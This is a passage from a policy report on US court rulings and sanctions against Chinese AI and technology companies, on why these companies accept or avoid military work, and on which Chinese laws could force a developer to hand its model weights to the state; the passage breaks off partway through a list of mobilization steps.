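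The court dealt with the lobbying ban first. All of Alibaba's registered lobbyists, more than two dozen, withdrew after the listing, according to Engadget's *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban*. At the end of June the company asked for an emergency order. The Pentagon maintained that the ban was constitutional but agreed not to apply it to Alibaba while Judge Eumi Lee considered the matter. She approved this temporary arrangement on 5 July.

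Lee heard the arguments on 27 August and ruled on 26 October. She barred the Pentagon from refusing contracts to companies because they share lobbyists with Alibaba. According to Fakti's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, she found that Alibaba was likely to win its free-speech claim and had already lost chances to put its case to Congress and the government. She left Alibaba on the list because she first wanted to examine the evidence behind the Pentagon's decision.

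The ruling did not decide any of the Pentagon's claims about Alibaba, although it is sometimes described as a defeat for them. It also does not directly help other listed companies. The Legal 500's *Alibaba Wins Injunction Against DOW’s CMC Lobbying Ban* (2026), dated 24 November, notes that the Pentagon can still enforce the lobbying rule against contractors who share lobbyists with those companies. Two subsidiaries of the carmaker BYD filed their own suit over the rule in September. The main dispute over Alibaba's listing was still pending at the end of November.

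### How far the courts defer

Xiaomi, the phone maker, won the first important case of this kind in March 2021. The Pentagon had listed it under an older law. The listing brought a ban on American investment and a loss of as much as $44 billion in market value, according to Daily Maverick's *Xiaomi Jumps After U.S. Trading Ban on Phone Maker Is Halted* (2021). The Pentagon's evidence was the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI and a state award to its founder, Lei Jun. Judge Rudolph Contreras replied that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004, including the head of a chilli sauce company, according to ECNS's *Court blocks Trump ban on phone maker* (2021). Contreras suspended the ban and wrote that he was "somewhat skeptical" that weighty national security interests were at stake.

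The Pentagon could use such evidence more easily today, at least on paper. Congress wrote the "single champion" title into the law in 2024, so a judge can no longer dismiss it as irrelevant to military-civil fusion. The Pentagon treats "little giant" in a similar way. Companies now have to dispute whether they hold a title or affiliation, and it is much harder for them to argue that the tie is unrelated to the armed forces.

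The case of the drone maker DJI shows how little evidence can be enough to support a Pentagon finding. The Pentagon found that DJI knowingly received help from China's military planning apparatus. Its published reasoning relied on DJI's recognition as a "National Enterprise Technology Center" by the state's economic planner, the National Development and Reform Commission. A news article said that the 1,636 such centres enjoyed subsidies and tax breaks. DJI objected that nothing showed it had received any of this money. On 14 August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon could reasonably infer that it had. Judge Bradley Garcia wrote for the court that the threshold for substantial evidence "is not high".

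DJI won on one point. The Pentagon's report had a section on how DJI contributes to the Chinese defence industry, but officials had blacked out everything except the heading. The district judge, who ruled for the Pentagon in September 2025, had filled the gap with facts from elsewhere in the record. Garcia rejected this because a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. He sent the case back so the lower court could read the secret version. DJI stays on the list in the meantime, and it may never see all the evidence against it.

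Four days later the same court ruled for Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the judges held that the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it. They did not consider whether the evidence was good enough. The Pentagon argued that a warning would let companies hide their ties, for example by moving assets into new firms. The court found no specific reason to expect this from Hesai, a publicly traded company that had already been on the list and knew officials were watching it.

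DJI had also made a due process claim, but lost because its lawyers argued it differently. A company has to show that the government damaged its reputation and also took something else from it. Hesai pointed to its automatic exclusion from government contracts. DJI argued only that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, which was hard to believe of a company with about 90% of the world's consumer drone market. The two rulings therefore do not conflict, and future companies will presumably make Hesai's argument.

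A third August ruling concerned the June 2026 list. The Pentagon had listed WuXi AppTec, a drug research company, for alleged indirect ownership by SASAC and alleged indirect affiliation with the PLA and the defence industry agency. On 7 August Chief Judge James Boasberg barred the Pentagon from enforcing the listing for now. He found all three of its reasons factually deficient, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The ruling is probably Alibaba's most encouraging precedent, because its listing also depends on indirect ties. In August, Alibaba's lawyers sent Lee two recent decisions, apparently the WuXi and Hesai rulings, judging by the dates.

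| Company | Ruling | What the judges thought of the evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | District court, March 2021 | Very weak | Investment ban suspended |
| WuXi AppTec | District court, 7 August 2026 | All three reasons deficient | Listing unenforceable for now |
| DJI | Appeals court, 14 August 2026 | Enough on state assistance; undecided on contribution | Still listed; lower court to look again |
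| Hesai | Appeals court, 18 August 2026 | Not considered | Pentagon must give notice and hear the company |
| Alibaba | District court, 26 October 2026 | Not yet considered | Still listed; lobbying ban suspended |

Judges have become stricter about procedure and about reasons that the Pentagon keeps entirely secret, but the appeals court still gives officials wide latitude to draw conclusions from limited evidence. The Washington rulings do not bind Lee, whose court is in California, though she may follow them. Even if Alibaba won on Hesai's grounds, the Pentagon could show it the evidence, read its reply and list the company again.

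### Zhipu and Alibaba's subsidiary on the Entity List

Zhipu is the only frontier developer that the US government has formally listed because of its AI research. The Commerce Department's accusation that this research helped China's military bears much more directly on PLA access than an affiliation with MIIT does. But the department published no evidence with the accusation, and did not say whether Zhipu had worked with a military unit or had only developed technology that the military could use.

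A company would also find it hard to test the accusation in court. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules of judicial review, under which Xiaomi and WuXi won their cases. A company can ask the Commerce Department to reconsider or bring a constitutional claim, but it can't easily get a judge to weigh the facts.

The listing makes it harder for Zhipu to buy American chips, software and equipment. It does not affect Zhipu's Chinese customers, including military ones. Zhipu has kept releasing strong models since January 2025, so the listing has not stopped its research, though the company might have moved faster without it.

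On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, and six companies connected to Megaspeed, a cloud firm that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* found company records of a 2024 agreement in which a Megaspeed affiliate pledged computer and network equipment to Apex as security for its obligations. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

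According to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, the department cited a significant risk that the seven companies were or could become involved in diversion, but gave no details of any violation by Apex. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and was defending a Chinese company, but its description fits the legal test, which allows a listing for future risk. Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* notes that a listing is a trade measure and does not prove a crime. The case concerns Alibaba's access to American chips, and no one has alleged that Apex passed chips to the military. If the chips did reach Alibaba, they might have helped it train better models, which the PLA could then download.

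### The order against DeepSeek

The Homeland Security order concerns the security of American government data, not help to the PLA. Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on 24 July 2026 under a 2018 law on federal supply chain security, and the government made it public on 19 October. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to 26 June, but most reports say July.

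The order gives several reasons. DeepSeek stores users' data on servers in China, where the government has wide legal powers to obtain it. An American official who typed sensitive information into the chatbot could be passing it to Beijing. DeepSeek also collects personal information from people who open accounts, and may identify them by the characteristics of their devices. The order also cites serious security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app and warns that the models could contain malware, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026).

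Most of these reasons apply to DeepSeek's own app and website, not to published weights that an agency runs on its own servers. The order nevertheless covers third-party products built with DeepSeek's models, wherever they run. Of these reasons, only the possibility of hidden malicious behaviour in the weights could justify such a broad ban, and the department presented it as a risk, not as something it had found.

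Civilian agencies had to stop buying DeepSeek's products immediately and remove those they had unless they obtained an exception, for which they had 60 days to apply to CISA. The secretary must review the order every year. The order does not cover the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or national security systems because other officials are responsible for those, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Some agencies had acted much earlier. The Pentagon's network agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, eight days after the release of R1, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*.

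## Why private AI companies avoid or accept military work

A Chinese AI company that sells to the PLA risks losing American chips, foreign investors and overseas customers, while one that refuses risks offending a government that can do it great damage. For the frontier developers, both risks are much larger than any payment the PLA is publicly known to make for AI, so the money hardly affects their decision. A small software firm with no foreign business has less to lose and may need the money.

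### What a company risks abroad

Chips are the most obvious loss, since an Entity Listing cuts a company off from most American suppliers. Zhipu, listed since January 2025, says limited computing power is holding back its growth and hurting its service at busy times, according to Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai'nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*. The listing is only part of the cause, because American export controls also restrict sales of advanced chips to unlisted Chinese companies.

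Investors may matter more to companies with large losses. MiniMax (2026) reported an adjusted loss of $293 million for the first half of the year and $1.32 billion in cash at the end of June, enough for a little over two years at that rate. In July it raised HK$16.04 billion (about $2 billion) from shares and bonds, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*. If sanctions drove away such investors, MiniMax would have to cut its research or find new funding in China, possibly from the state.

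So far, though, US government listings have not stopped Chinese developers from raising money on the capital markets. Zhipu went public in Hong Kong a year after it joined the Entity List and raised about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) more in July 2026 (李, 2026, *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%*). Alibaba launched a $10 billion share placement in August, two months after the Pentagon listed it (The Straits Times, *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*). A Treasury ban on trading their shares would do much more harm, but neither company has faced one.

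American partners can leave a Chinese company quickly when they have to choose between it and business tied to the Pentagon. More than two dozen of Alibaba's lobbyists withdrew within weeks. Alibaba argued that no established lobbying firm would give up access to tens of thousands of Pentagon contractors to represent one Chinese client, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist*. An American cloud company or chip supplier with Pentagon business might make the same choice.

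### What it might gain at home

McFaul and colleagues list subsidies and a better reputation among the benefits of being a registered military supplier. Both matter more to an unknown firm than to Alibaba or Tencent, which are already known nationwide and can raise billions without them.

Political protection could be a stronger reason to accept military work. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticized China's banking system as outdated. In early November the authorities suspended the $37 billion share sale of its finance affiliate, Ant, and Ma disappeared from public view later that month. Alibaba later paid a $2.75 billion fine for forcing merchants to choose between shopping platforms. The Pentagon included news reports about Ma's disappearance in its court evidence, according to Global Voices' *Alibaba sues Pentagon to denounce being classified as a Chinese military affiliate*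 (2026). The episode isn't evidence that Alibaba does military work, but it gives the company a strong reason to stay on good terms with Beijing. A PLA contract probably would not have protected Ma, since the purges of the past few years have removed even executives of state arms companies.

Access to Chinese chips is a third possible benefit. In his article on QOSHE, Charles Sun argues that American export controls have made private firms depend on Huawei's processors, and that using them may have become an unofficial condition for winning state contracts. These firms have a reason to show loyalty, and a PLA contract is a visible way to do it. Sun's main example, 100 Trust, advertises its Chinese-made components. But this shows that Chinese chips help a firm win military contracts, and Sun offers no case of a military contract helping a firm get chips. Alibaba designs its own chips. Zhipu,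 which has no known PLA contract, says it tested its GLM-5.3-Flash model entirely on Chinese chips, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026).

### One contract against a company's revenue

Nontraditional vendors won PLA AI contracts worth an average of $170,048 each in 2023 and 2024. The table shows how long three frontier developers take to earn that much.

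| Developer | Period | Revenue | Time to earn $170,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | First half of 2026 | $142 million | 5.2 hours |
| Zhipu | August 2026, as a yearly rate | $1.6 billion | 56 minutes |
| MiniMax | First half of 2026 | $116.6 million | 6.3 hours |
| MiniMax | August 2026, as a yearly rate | $800 million | 1.9 hours |
| Alibaba's cloud business | July to September 2026 | $9.09 billion | 2.5 minutes |

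Zhipu's August figure of $1.6 billion in annualized revenue comes from Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026), and MiniMax's figure comes from Ekonomim. Such figures usually multiply the latest month by twelve, so they would overstate income if demand fell. The Alibaba figure comes from Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings*. At that rate, Alibaba's cloud business earns as much in five and a half days as the combined value of all the PLA's AI notices that listed a price over two years.

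MiniMax has the most to lose abroad. It earned 60.8% of its first-half revenue, or $70.8 million, outside mainland China (卜, 2026, *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%*). By comparison, all 243 nontraditional vendors in the CSET study together earned about $25 million in an average half-year from the contracts with a published price.

A company should accept a military contract only if the profit exceeds the expected loss, which is the added chance of losing its foreign business multiplied by what that business earns. Zhipu's gross margin was 50% in early 2025, when it still earned most of its money from local installations, so an average contract might bring in $85,000 in gross profit. If MiniMax's overall margin of 17.9% also holds abroad, its overseas business earns about $25.3 million a year in gross profit. MiniMax should then refuse the contract if it adds more than about one chance in 300 of losing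 that business for a year. Ten contracts a year, the rate at which iFlytek Digital won them, would justify a risk of about one in 30. Both thresholds are too high, because MiniMax's overseas revenue more than tripled in a year and it would also lose future growth under a ban.

Refusing military work could also cost a company money. If turning down the PLA raised the chance of a fine like Alibaba's by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $27.5 million, more than the value of 160 average contracts. Nobody outside the companies can estimate that chance, and there is no known case of Beijing punishing an AI developer for declining military work. Developers may seldom have to refuse, since a PLA unit that wants Qwen can hire an integrator to deploy it without asking Alibaba.

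These sums are based on public contracts from 2023 and 2024, and the PLA may pay much more in secret. A classified contract worth $50 million a year would tempt MiniMax, but it would be less than a day's revenue for Alibaba's cloud business.

Whether a company accepts military work also depends on the type of work. Installing a model on an army's own servers uses none of Zhipu's scarce computing capacity, and local installation has had higher profit margins than selling access online. Even so, Zhipu is moving away from it. Its revenue from installing general-purpose models fell from 148 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 67 million a year later, while online access grew to 86.5% of total revenue, according to 李. Zhipu, which had looked like the company best suited to military installations, is also considering partnerships with global cloud providers to expand abroad.

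### How far to trust a denial

After the Pentagon listed Alibaba, the company told the press that it was neither a military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy. It also complained that the listing "casts a shadow over every US relationship the company maintains", according to Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026). Baidu, BYD and WuXi AppTec also rejected their listings.

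A company that secretly worked for the PLA would also deny it, so a general denial is weak evidence. Alibaba has repeated its denial in an American court, where a false statement could have consequences. But judges in such cases normally review the evidence that the agency collected, so Alibaba does not have to disclose its own records to sue. Whether a company sues is also weak evidence. Tencent and Baidu had not sued by early October, but that could mean their lawyers expected to lose.

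The denials are also carefully limited. Alibaba describes its customers as commercial but does not promise to turn the PLA away. Denying American accusations does not hurt the company at home, where a state newspaper printed the denial with approval, but publicly promising never to serve the Chinese armed forces could. The denials are therefore decent evidence that these companies do not openly sell to the PLA, but not evidence of how they would answer a private request.

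Specific denials are more useful because outsiders can check them against the record. Baidu's 2024 denial of a partnership with a military laboratory, for example, is consistent with what the researchers published. Alibaba's claim to have no military ties is harder to reconcile with Qianxun, its venture with the arms maker Norinco. Alibaba gave up its 50% share in 2018, but its executives allegedly still control a large stake, according to Global Voices.

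Alibaba also argues that obeying Chinese regulations is not a military tie, since American companies in China must obey them too. That is a good answer to most of the Pentagon's material on censorship. The filing suggests that Alibaba went further than the rules require by building an automatic filter called Green AI and selling it to other companies, but this is not military work either.

### Licences and pledges against military use

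Some Chinese companies have formally banned military use of their products. In April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the drone maker DJI suspended business in both countries. It said its distributors had agreed not to sell to customers who clearly planned to use its products for military purposes. Both armies kept flying DJI drones, which soldiers and volunteers could buy in ordinary shops. In October 2022, the robot maker Unitree joined Boston Dynamics and others in a pledge not to arm their general-purpose robots. The PLA has since shown armed Unitree robot dogs in drills. Despite these promises, the Pentagon has since put both companies on its list of Chinese military companies.

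AI developers have made similar promises and dropped them. Zhipu's licence for ChatGLM-6B, its open model of March 2023, prohibited military use, and so did DeepSeek's original licence for V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which has no such clause, and Zhipu adopted the same licence for new models that April. Both companies probably switched because developers prefer simple licences. Zhipu may have cared less about American opinion after its Entity Listing three months earlier, but that would not explain DeepSeek's switch, since DeepSeek was not on any list.

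The old clauses may never have had much effect. A Norinco institute based a patent on ChatGLM in 2025, and nothing suggests that Zhipu objected. Unlike Meta, Zhipu could have sued in a Chinese court, but a Chinese start-up would be very unlikely to sue a state arms maker for helping the country's defence.

### Selling the defence business to the executives

A company could also separate itself from military work by selling the part that does it. iFlytek did something like this in 2021 when it sold its shares in iFlytek Digital. However, iFlytek's own executives reportedly ended up as the owners, and the business became the most successful nontraditional vendor in the CSET data. This suggests that reluctance to arm the PLA may not have been the motive for the sale.

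iFlytek had been on the Entity List since late 2019, so the sale could not have been meant to keep it off. The sale may have protected iFlytek from further sanctions, made it easier for the smaller company to buy foreign parts, or made money for the executives. Whatever the reason, the case is evidence that a company may want to distance itself on paper from military contracts while its leaders still profit from them.

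### Companies that bid freely

Many private firms show no sign of reluctance to do military work. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 Chinese companies named as partners on Nvidia's website had won contracts since 2022 from buyers on the Entity List for their military ties. The buyers included five of the Seven Sons, subsidiaries of three large defence contractors and one PLA unit. The average contract was worth about 1.7 million yuan ($250,000).

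These firms bid for modest sums even though Nvidia could drop them as partners. However, the 23 firms are less than a fifth of the more than 120 partners Nvidia lists in China, and most of the buyers were universities and companies, not military units. The records also do not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

Small integrators risk even less. According to Sun, the firms winning the PLA's main AI integration contracts are not on any American restricted list, and if Washington did list one, its owner could dissolve it and register the same team under a new name. But many PLA tenders require three years of operation, so the new company could not bid on them until it had operated that long, and it would probably have to reapply for its secrecy clearance. An American listing could therefore still hurt a small military supplier, but only slowly, and only if officials had identified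 the firm.

### Do sanctions deter military work or encourage it?

Sanctions may make PLA contracts less risky for the companies they hit, because a company on the Entity List has already lost most of its access to American chips. If Sun is right that reliance on Huawei's chips pushes private firms to show loyalty, a listing that cuts off American chips should increase that pressure.

The argument is correct about chips, but a listed company still has other things to lose. Zhipu can sell online access abroad, raise money in Hong Kong and look for foreign cloud partners, and it could lose all three if evidence of military contracts emerged. A company suing to get off the Pentagon's list also has reason for caution, because proof of PLA work would ruin its case. Listing therefore reduces what a company risks by taking military work, but frontier developers still stand to lose much more than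 an average contract is worth.

Another weakness of deterrence is that it works only if a company can avoid punishment by staying away from the PLA. The Pentagon listed Alibaba and Baidu for ties to civilian state bodies, so refusing every military contract might not have kept either company off the list. iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts but drew far less attention than Alibaba.

The public record of conduct before and after listing is thin.

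| Company | Listing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | Entity List, late 2019 | Helped build state voice surveillance | Sold iFlytek Digital in 2021; that firm won 20 PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024 |
| Zhipu | Entity List, January 2025 | A military buyer sought its GLM models in October 2024 | No known PLA contract; two House committees reported visits by people linked to the Cyberspace Force |
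| Alibaba | Pentagon list, June 2026 | Half-owned a venture with Norinco until 2018 | Sued the Pentagon; bought a stake in a state-owned satellite company |

None of these cases shows that a listing caused more military work. CSET's contract data start in 2023, too late to show whether iFlytek's military sales rose after 2019. The visits to Zhipu may have begun before its listing. In September 2026, Alibaba bought a stake in Shanghai Spacecom, which is building a satellite internet network similar to Starlink. According to Global Voices, Alibaba wanted the stake for its location services. The network could also be useful to an army, and the purchase came three months after Alibaba's listing, which suggests that the company was not cutting its state ties to satisfy Washington.

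### Publishing weights instead of signing contracts

A developer that publishes its models can be useful to the PLA without taking these risks, because integrators can install the models without its help. Beijing gets a capable model for its armed forces, and the developer can take credit for serving the country without signing a military contract.

There is little evidence that Chinese companies publish their models in order to help the PLA. Open release attracts foreign programmers, some of whom later pay for the company's online service, and it lets a little-known laboratory compete with OpenAI. Those motives are enough to explain the practice, and Meta published Llama without any wish to help the PLA. The Chinese developers surely know that military units use their models, since Chinese procurement notices name them. Continuing to publish with that knowledge is different from intending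 to help the PLA, though the PLA gets the same models in either case.

The companies' recent behaviour also suggests that they publish models for commercial reasons. Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, and Alibaba kept its newest flagship closed. A company that published mainly to help the armed forces would have wanted them to have its strongest models first. Zhipu has more reason to hold models back than it did in 2025, because it now relies mainly on income from online access, and customers who run a downloaded model on their own machines do not pay for that. The PLA's free supply of models therefore depends on business decisions, which the companies could change without a request from Beijing or Washington.

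## Legal powers to compel a private company

If a developer kept its strongest model private and refused to sell it to the PLA, the state could turn to its laws on defence, intelligence and data. These laws give officials much more power during a declared mobilization than in peacetime. Most of them predate the question of whether the state can requisition model weights, so the entries on weights below are interpretations of general wording.

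| Law | Who can use it | When | Weights | Computing | Staff and further research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Defense Law (2020) | The state, through governments at county level and above | Mobilization | Possibly, as "other properties" | Yes | Companies must carry out mobilization tasks |
| National Defense Mobilization Law (revised 2026) | The legislature decides and the president declares | Mobilization | Probably | Yes | Defence service, and research on military products |
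| National Intelligence Law (2017) | Civilian and military intelligence bodies, and the police | At any time, for intelligence work | Arguable | Arguable | Help with a particular task |
| Data Security Law (2021) | Police and state security bodies | At any time, for national security or a criminal case | Probably, as data | No | Only help with retrieving the data |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Civilian regulators | Inspections of public AI services | No, only explanations | No | Technical help with the inspection |

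### Defence and mobilization

Article 47 of the National Defense Law provides for mobilization when China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests" come under threat. Companies must then carry out the tasks they are assigned. Article 51 allows the state to "expropriate or requisition" equipment, facilities, vehicles, premises and "other properties", according to the official English translation in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020). Expropriation normally takes ownership permanently, while requisition takes temporary use. Servers clearly fall under this article, and model weights could count as "other properties".

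Local governments must pay fair compensation, but only for direct economic losses. This rule works better for ships than for software, because a developer that hands over a copy of its weights still has the original. Its direct loss might be close to zero even if training cost tens of millions of dollars. It could lose far more later if the copy leaked or foreign customers left, but officials could treat those losses as indirect.

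In peacetime the same law gives the military little power to compel a company. Article 54 requires companies that accept military orders to deliver goods and services of proper quality, but it does not require any company to accept an order. Article 56 calls on organizations to support national defence and to give the armed forces "convenience or other assistance" in training and operations. An officer could cite Article 56 when asking Moonshot for help, but the article does not specify what Moonshot would have to provide and sets no penalty for refusing.

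Under the 2010 version of the National Defense Mobilization Law, translated in Lexis China's *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010), the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on a nationwide or regional mobilization, and the president issues the decree. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission may act before the Standing Committee decides, reporting to it as they do so. These rules prevent an individual general or ministry from declaring a mobilization, but they limit Xi much less, since he is president and chairs the Commission.

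The 2010 National Defense Mobilization Law allowed governments to requisition civilian resources when stockpiles ran short. A military unit submitted its request to the local government, which took the property, registered it and gave the owner a receipt. Every organization had to accept a lawful requisition, as SHINE's *Mobilization law for defense meets key test* noted when the law passed. The law defined civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials. The Chinese word for materials, *wuzi*, usually means physical goods, so a company could have argued that model weights were exempt, but officials could have requisitioned the servers that held them.

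### What changed in 2026

China's legislature adopted a revised mobilization law on 28 August 2026, effective 1 October. According to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026), a new provision says that the state "promotes the application of advanced technologies" in mobilization and develops capabilities in emerging fields. AI is an obvious candidate, but the provision sets state policy and does not require companies to hand anything over.

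Samantha Hoffman, who studies Chinese mobilization, writes in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that two articles of the April draft extended existing duties on stockpiling and priority supply to data and software. If the final law kept those articles, a company can no longer argue that the duties cover only physical goods. Hoffman concludes that a model such as Kimi K3 is now a "mobilizable asset", which is a fair reading for wartime.

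She also argues that advanced technology must now always be dual-use, meaning suitable for both civilian and military purposes. This claim is harder to support because Article 9 of the April draft requires organizations to complete their lawful preparations in peacetime, but to carry out assigned tasks only after the state decides to mobilize. Those preparations can include answering official surveys of what a company could contribute, which is a much smaller duty than designing models for the army.

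Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) summarizes the law's final text article by article. Datenna sells research on Chinese companies' state and military links, so it has a commercial reason to stress the risks. According to its summary, Article 60 has companies in sectors such as telecommunications and cybersecurity provide defence services and train for them in peacetime. This might cover the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Tencent, but it less obviously covers a laboratory that only trains models. Article 45, which sets up a mobilization system for research, production and maintenance of military products, comes closest to giving the state power over a developer's future research, but officials would first have to treat a general-purpose model as a military product.

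Datenna also reads Article 7 as allowing the state to collect any data closely related to mobilization from any Chinese entity. In the April draft, Article 7 was one sentence saying that the state would establish a data support system for mobilization. Datenna's reading can be right only if the legislature later expanded the article considerably.

The Institute for the Study of War's *China Taiwan Update September 4 2026* (2026) argues that the revised mobilization law probably applies to more situations, including some short of war, because it covers threats to development interests. The update also treats the power to "expropriate" property as new. The National Defense Law has included both provisions since January 2021, but the revision still matters because it adds them to the law that officials would use to run a mobilization. Beijing could describe severe foreign sanctions as a threat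 to China's development interests and mobilize without a war. Datenna notes a new requirement that special mobilization measures be necessary, reasonable and timely, which gives a company a standard to appeal to, though little hope of winning.

### Intelligence and data

The National Intelligence Law is more useful to the PLA in peacetime because it does not depend on a mobilization. Article 7 requires all organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 allows intelligence bodies, which under Article 5 include the military's, to request necessary help. A Cyberspace Force unit that spies on foreign networks would probably qualify as one of these bodies. People who obstruct lawful intelligence work risk up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

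China's National Intelligence Law requires organizations to help only with intelligence work, so a military unit could not use it to obtain a model for logistics or drone control. Article 8 requires intelligence bodies to protect the lawful rights of organizations. Article 17 allows them to requisition vehicles, communications equipment, premises and buildings, which they must return and pay for, but it does not mention software. An agency could more easily justify asking a developer's engineers to search one program for flaws than demanding a permanent copy of the developer's model.

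The Data Security Law has a more specific procedure. Article 35 allows police and state security bodies to obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes after a strict approval process, and requires companies to cooperate. The law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which seems broad enough to include model weights. But Article 35 does not mention the PLA, so the military would need the police or the Ministry of State Security to request the weights and pass them on. Under Article 48, a company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $75,000), and the managers responsible up to 100,000 yuan each. At its August 2026 rate of revenue, Zhipu takes in 500,000 yuan about every 25 minutes. A developer would have much more reason to fear other action by the state than these fines.

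### Rules written for AI

AI-specific rules add little to these powers. Huanqiu's report on the amended Cybersecurity Law quotes a new Article 20, in force since January 2026, which provides for state support for AI research, training data and computing, along with closer safety supervision. Article 20 does not require developers to give models to the state.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI let regulators inspect public AI services and require providers to explain their training data and algorithms and give necessary technical help. The officials involved must keep trade secrets confidential. The measures do not apply to models that a company has not offered to the Chinese public, so they would not help the PLA obtain an unreleased model.

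### A general duty or a set of limited ones

Some analysts read these laws as one general duty to obey, citing the words "any organization" in Article 7 of the intelligence law, the vague grounds for mobilization and the lack of independent courts. Yang Tai-yuan, chairman of a Taiwanese security association, called the 2026 mobilization law a "blank check", according to Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*. In his view, the authorities could take over private and foreign-owned companies in China as well as state-owned ones if they thought it necessary.

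On the narrower reading, each law gives certain bodies specific powers for specific purposes. "In accordance with the law" would then mean that Article 7 adds no new powers, and an official would need another provision to justify a specific demand. Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, made a version of this argument to American regulators in 2018, saying that Chinese law did not oblige the company to put backdoors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied in 2019 that the wording mattered less than whether a company could refuse the government in practice.

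The narrower reading describes the texts better, because the articles on requisition would be unnecessary if every company already had to hand over whatever officials wanted. But Clarke's point is stronger as a prediction, since a developer that won a legal argument with a security agency would still need the government's approval for its next product. The narrow duties probably affect how officials and companies bargain. A developer that cannot safely refuse can still ask which article applies, offer to run the model itself for the agency, or suggest an older version. Outsiders rarely see such negotiations, so it is unclear how often companies succeed.

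### Pressure without a legal order

Chinese companies must allow Communist Party members on their staff to organize, and all large technology companies have Party committees. A committee can pass on what the leadership wants and report on managers, but it lacks the formal role in business decisions at a private company that it has at a state-owned one. According to the official explanations that accompanied the April 2026 drafts, a draft law on state assets provides for Party organizations in state-controlled companies to discuss major business matters. The law would not apply to a private developer such as Moonshot.

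Golden shares, officially called special management shares, give the state a formal position inside a private company. In 2021, a state-linked fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The stake in Alibaba's media subsidiary followed in 2023. The best-known cases are in media and online content, where Beijing wants to control what people see. A similar share in a model developer could give a state-appointed director early knowledge of new models and a say in their release, but one director could not order the company to work for the PLA.

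Regulators can also delay a product or a share sale, or open an investigation, without mentioning the military. After what happened to Ant and Jack Ma, managers do not need an explicit threat. Xi can also show favour, as he did in February 2025 when he met private business leaders including Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Baidu's shares fell when investors noticed that its founder, Robin Li, seemed to be absent. A meeting with Xi creates no legal duty, but it makes it harder for a founder to refuse a request made in Xi's name.

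Beijing has used its powers most openly to stop technology from leaving China. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company that had started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports and overseas investment, and the authorities later blocked it. The case shows that the state can stop a private AI company's owners from selling it to a foreigner, even after the company has moved its headquarters abroad. Reported travel limits on researchers may similarly stop staff from leaving. But blocking a sale is much easier than making a company work for the military, and there is no sign that the PLA received anything from Manus.

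### Obtaining an unreleased model

Suppose a private laboratory in Beijing has an unreleased model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. A Cyberspace Force unit wants the model's weights, and the laboratory's managers do not want to give them up.

In peacetime the unit would normally begin by offering a contract. If the company declined, the unit could make a request under the intelligence law, describing a specific intelligence task and why it needed this model. The company would have to give necessary help, but it could argue that running the unit's queries on its own servers was enough. If the unit insisted on the file, the Ministry of State Security could seek approval to obtain it under the Data Security Law. The ministry would have to present the request as protecting national security, which Chinese law defines broadly, and then agree to share the file. Each step is legally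 possible, but using the Data Security Law this way stretches a power meant for retrieving evidence and records. Officials would probably prefer to press the managers until they agreed to a contract, because the company would then also provide engineers.

A declared mobilization would remove most of these difficulties. The examples of requisition and staffing here follow the 2010 procedure, which the new law may have changed in detail:

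1. The Standing Committee decides to mobilize, and the president issues the decree.
2. The unit sends its requirement to the local government, which requisitions the company's servers with the model on them and issues a receipt.
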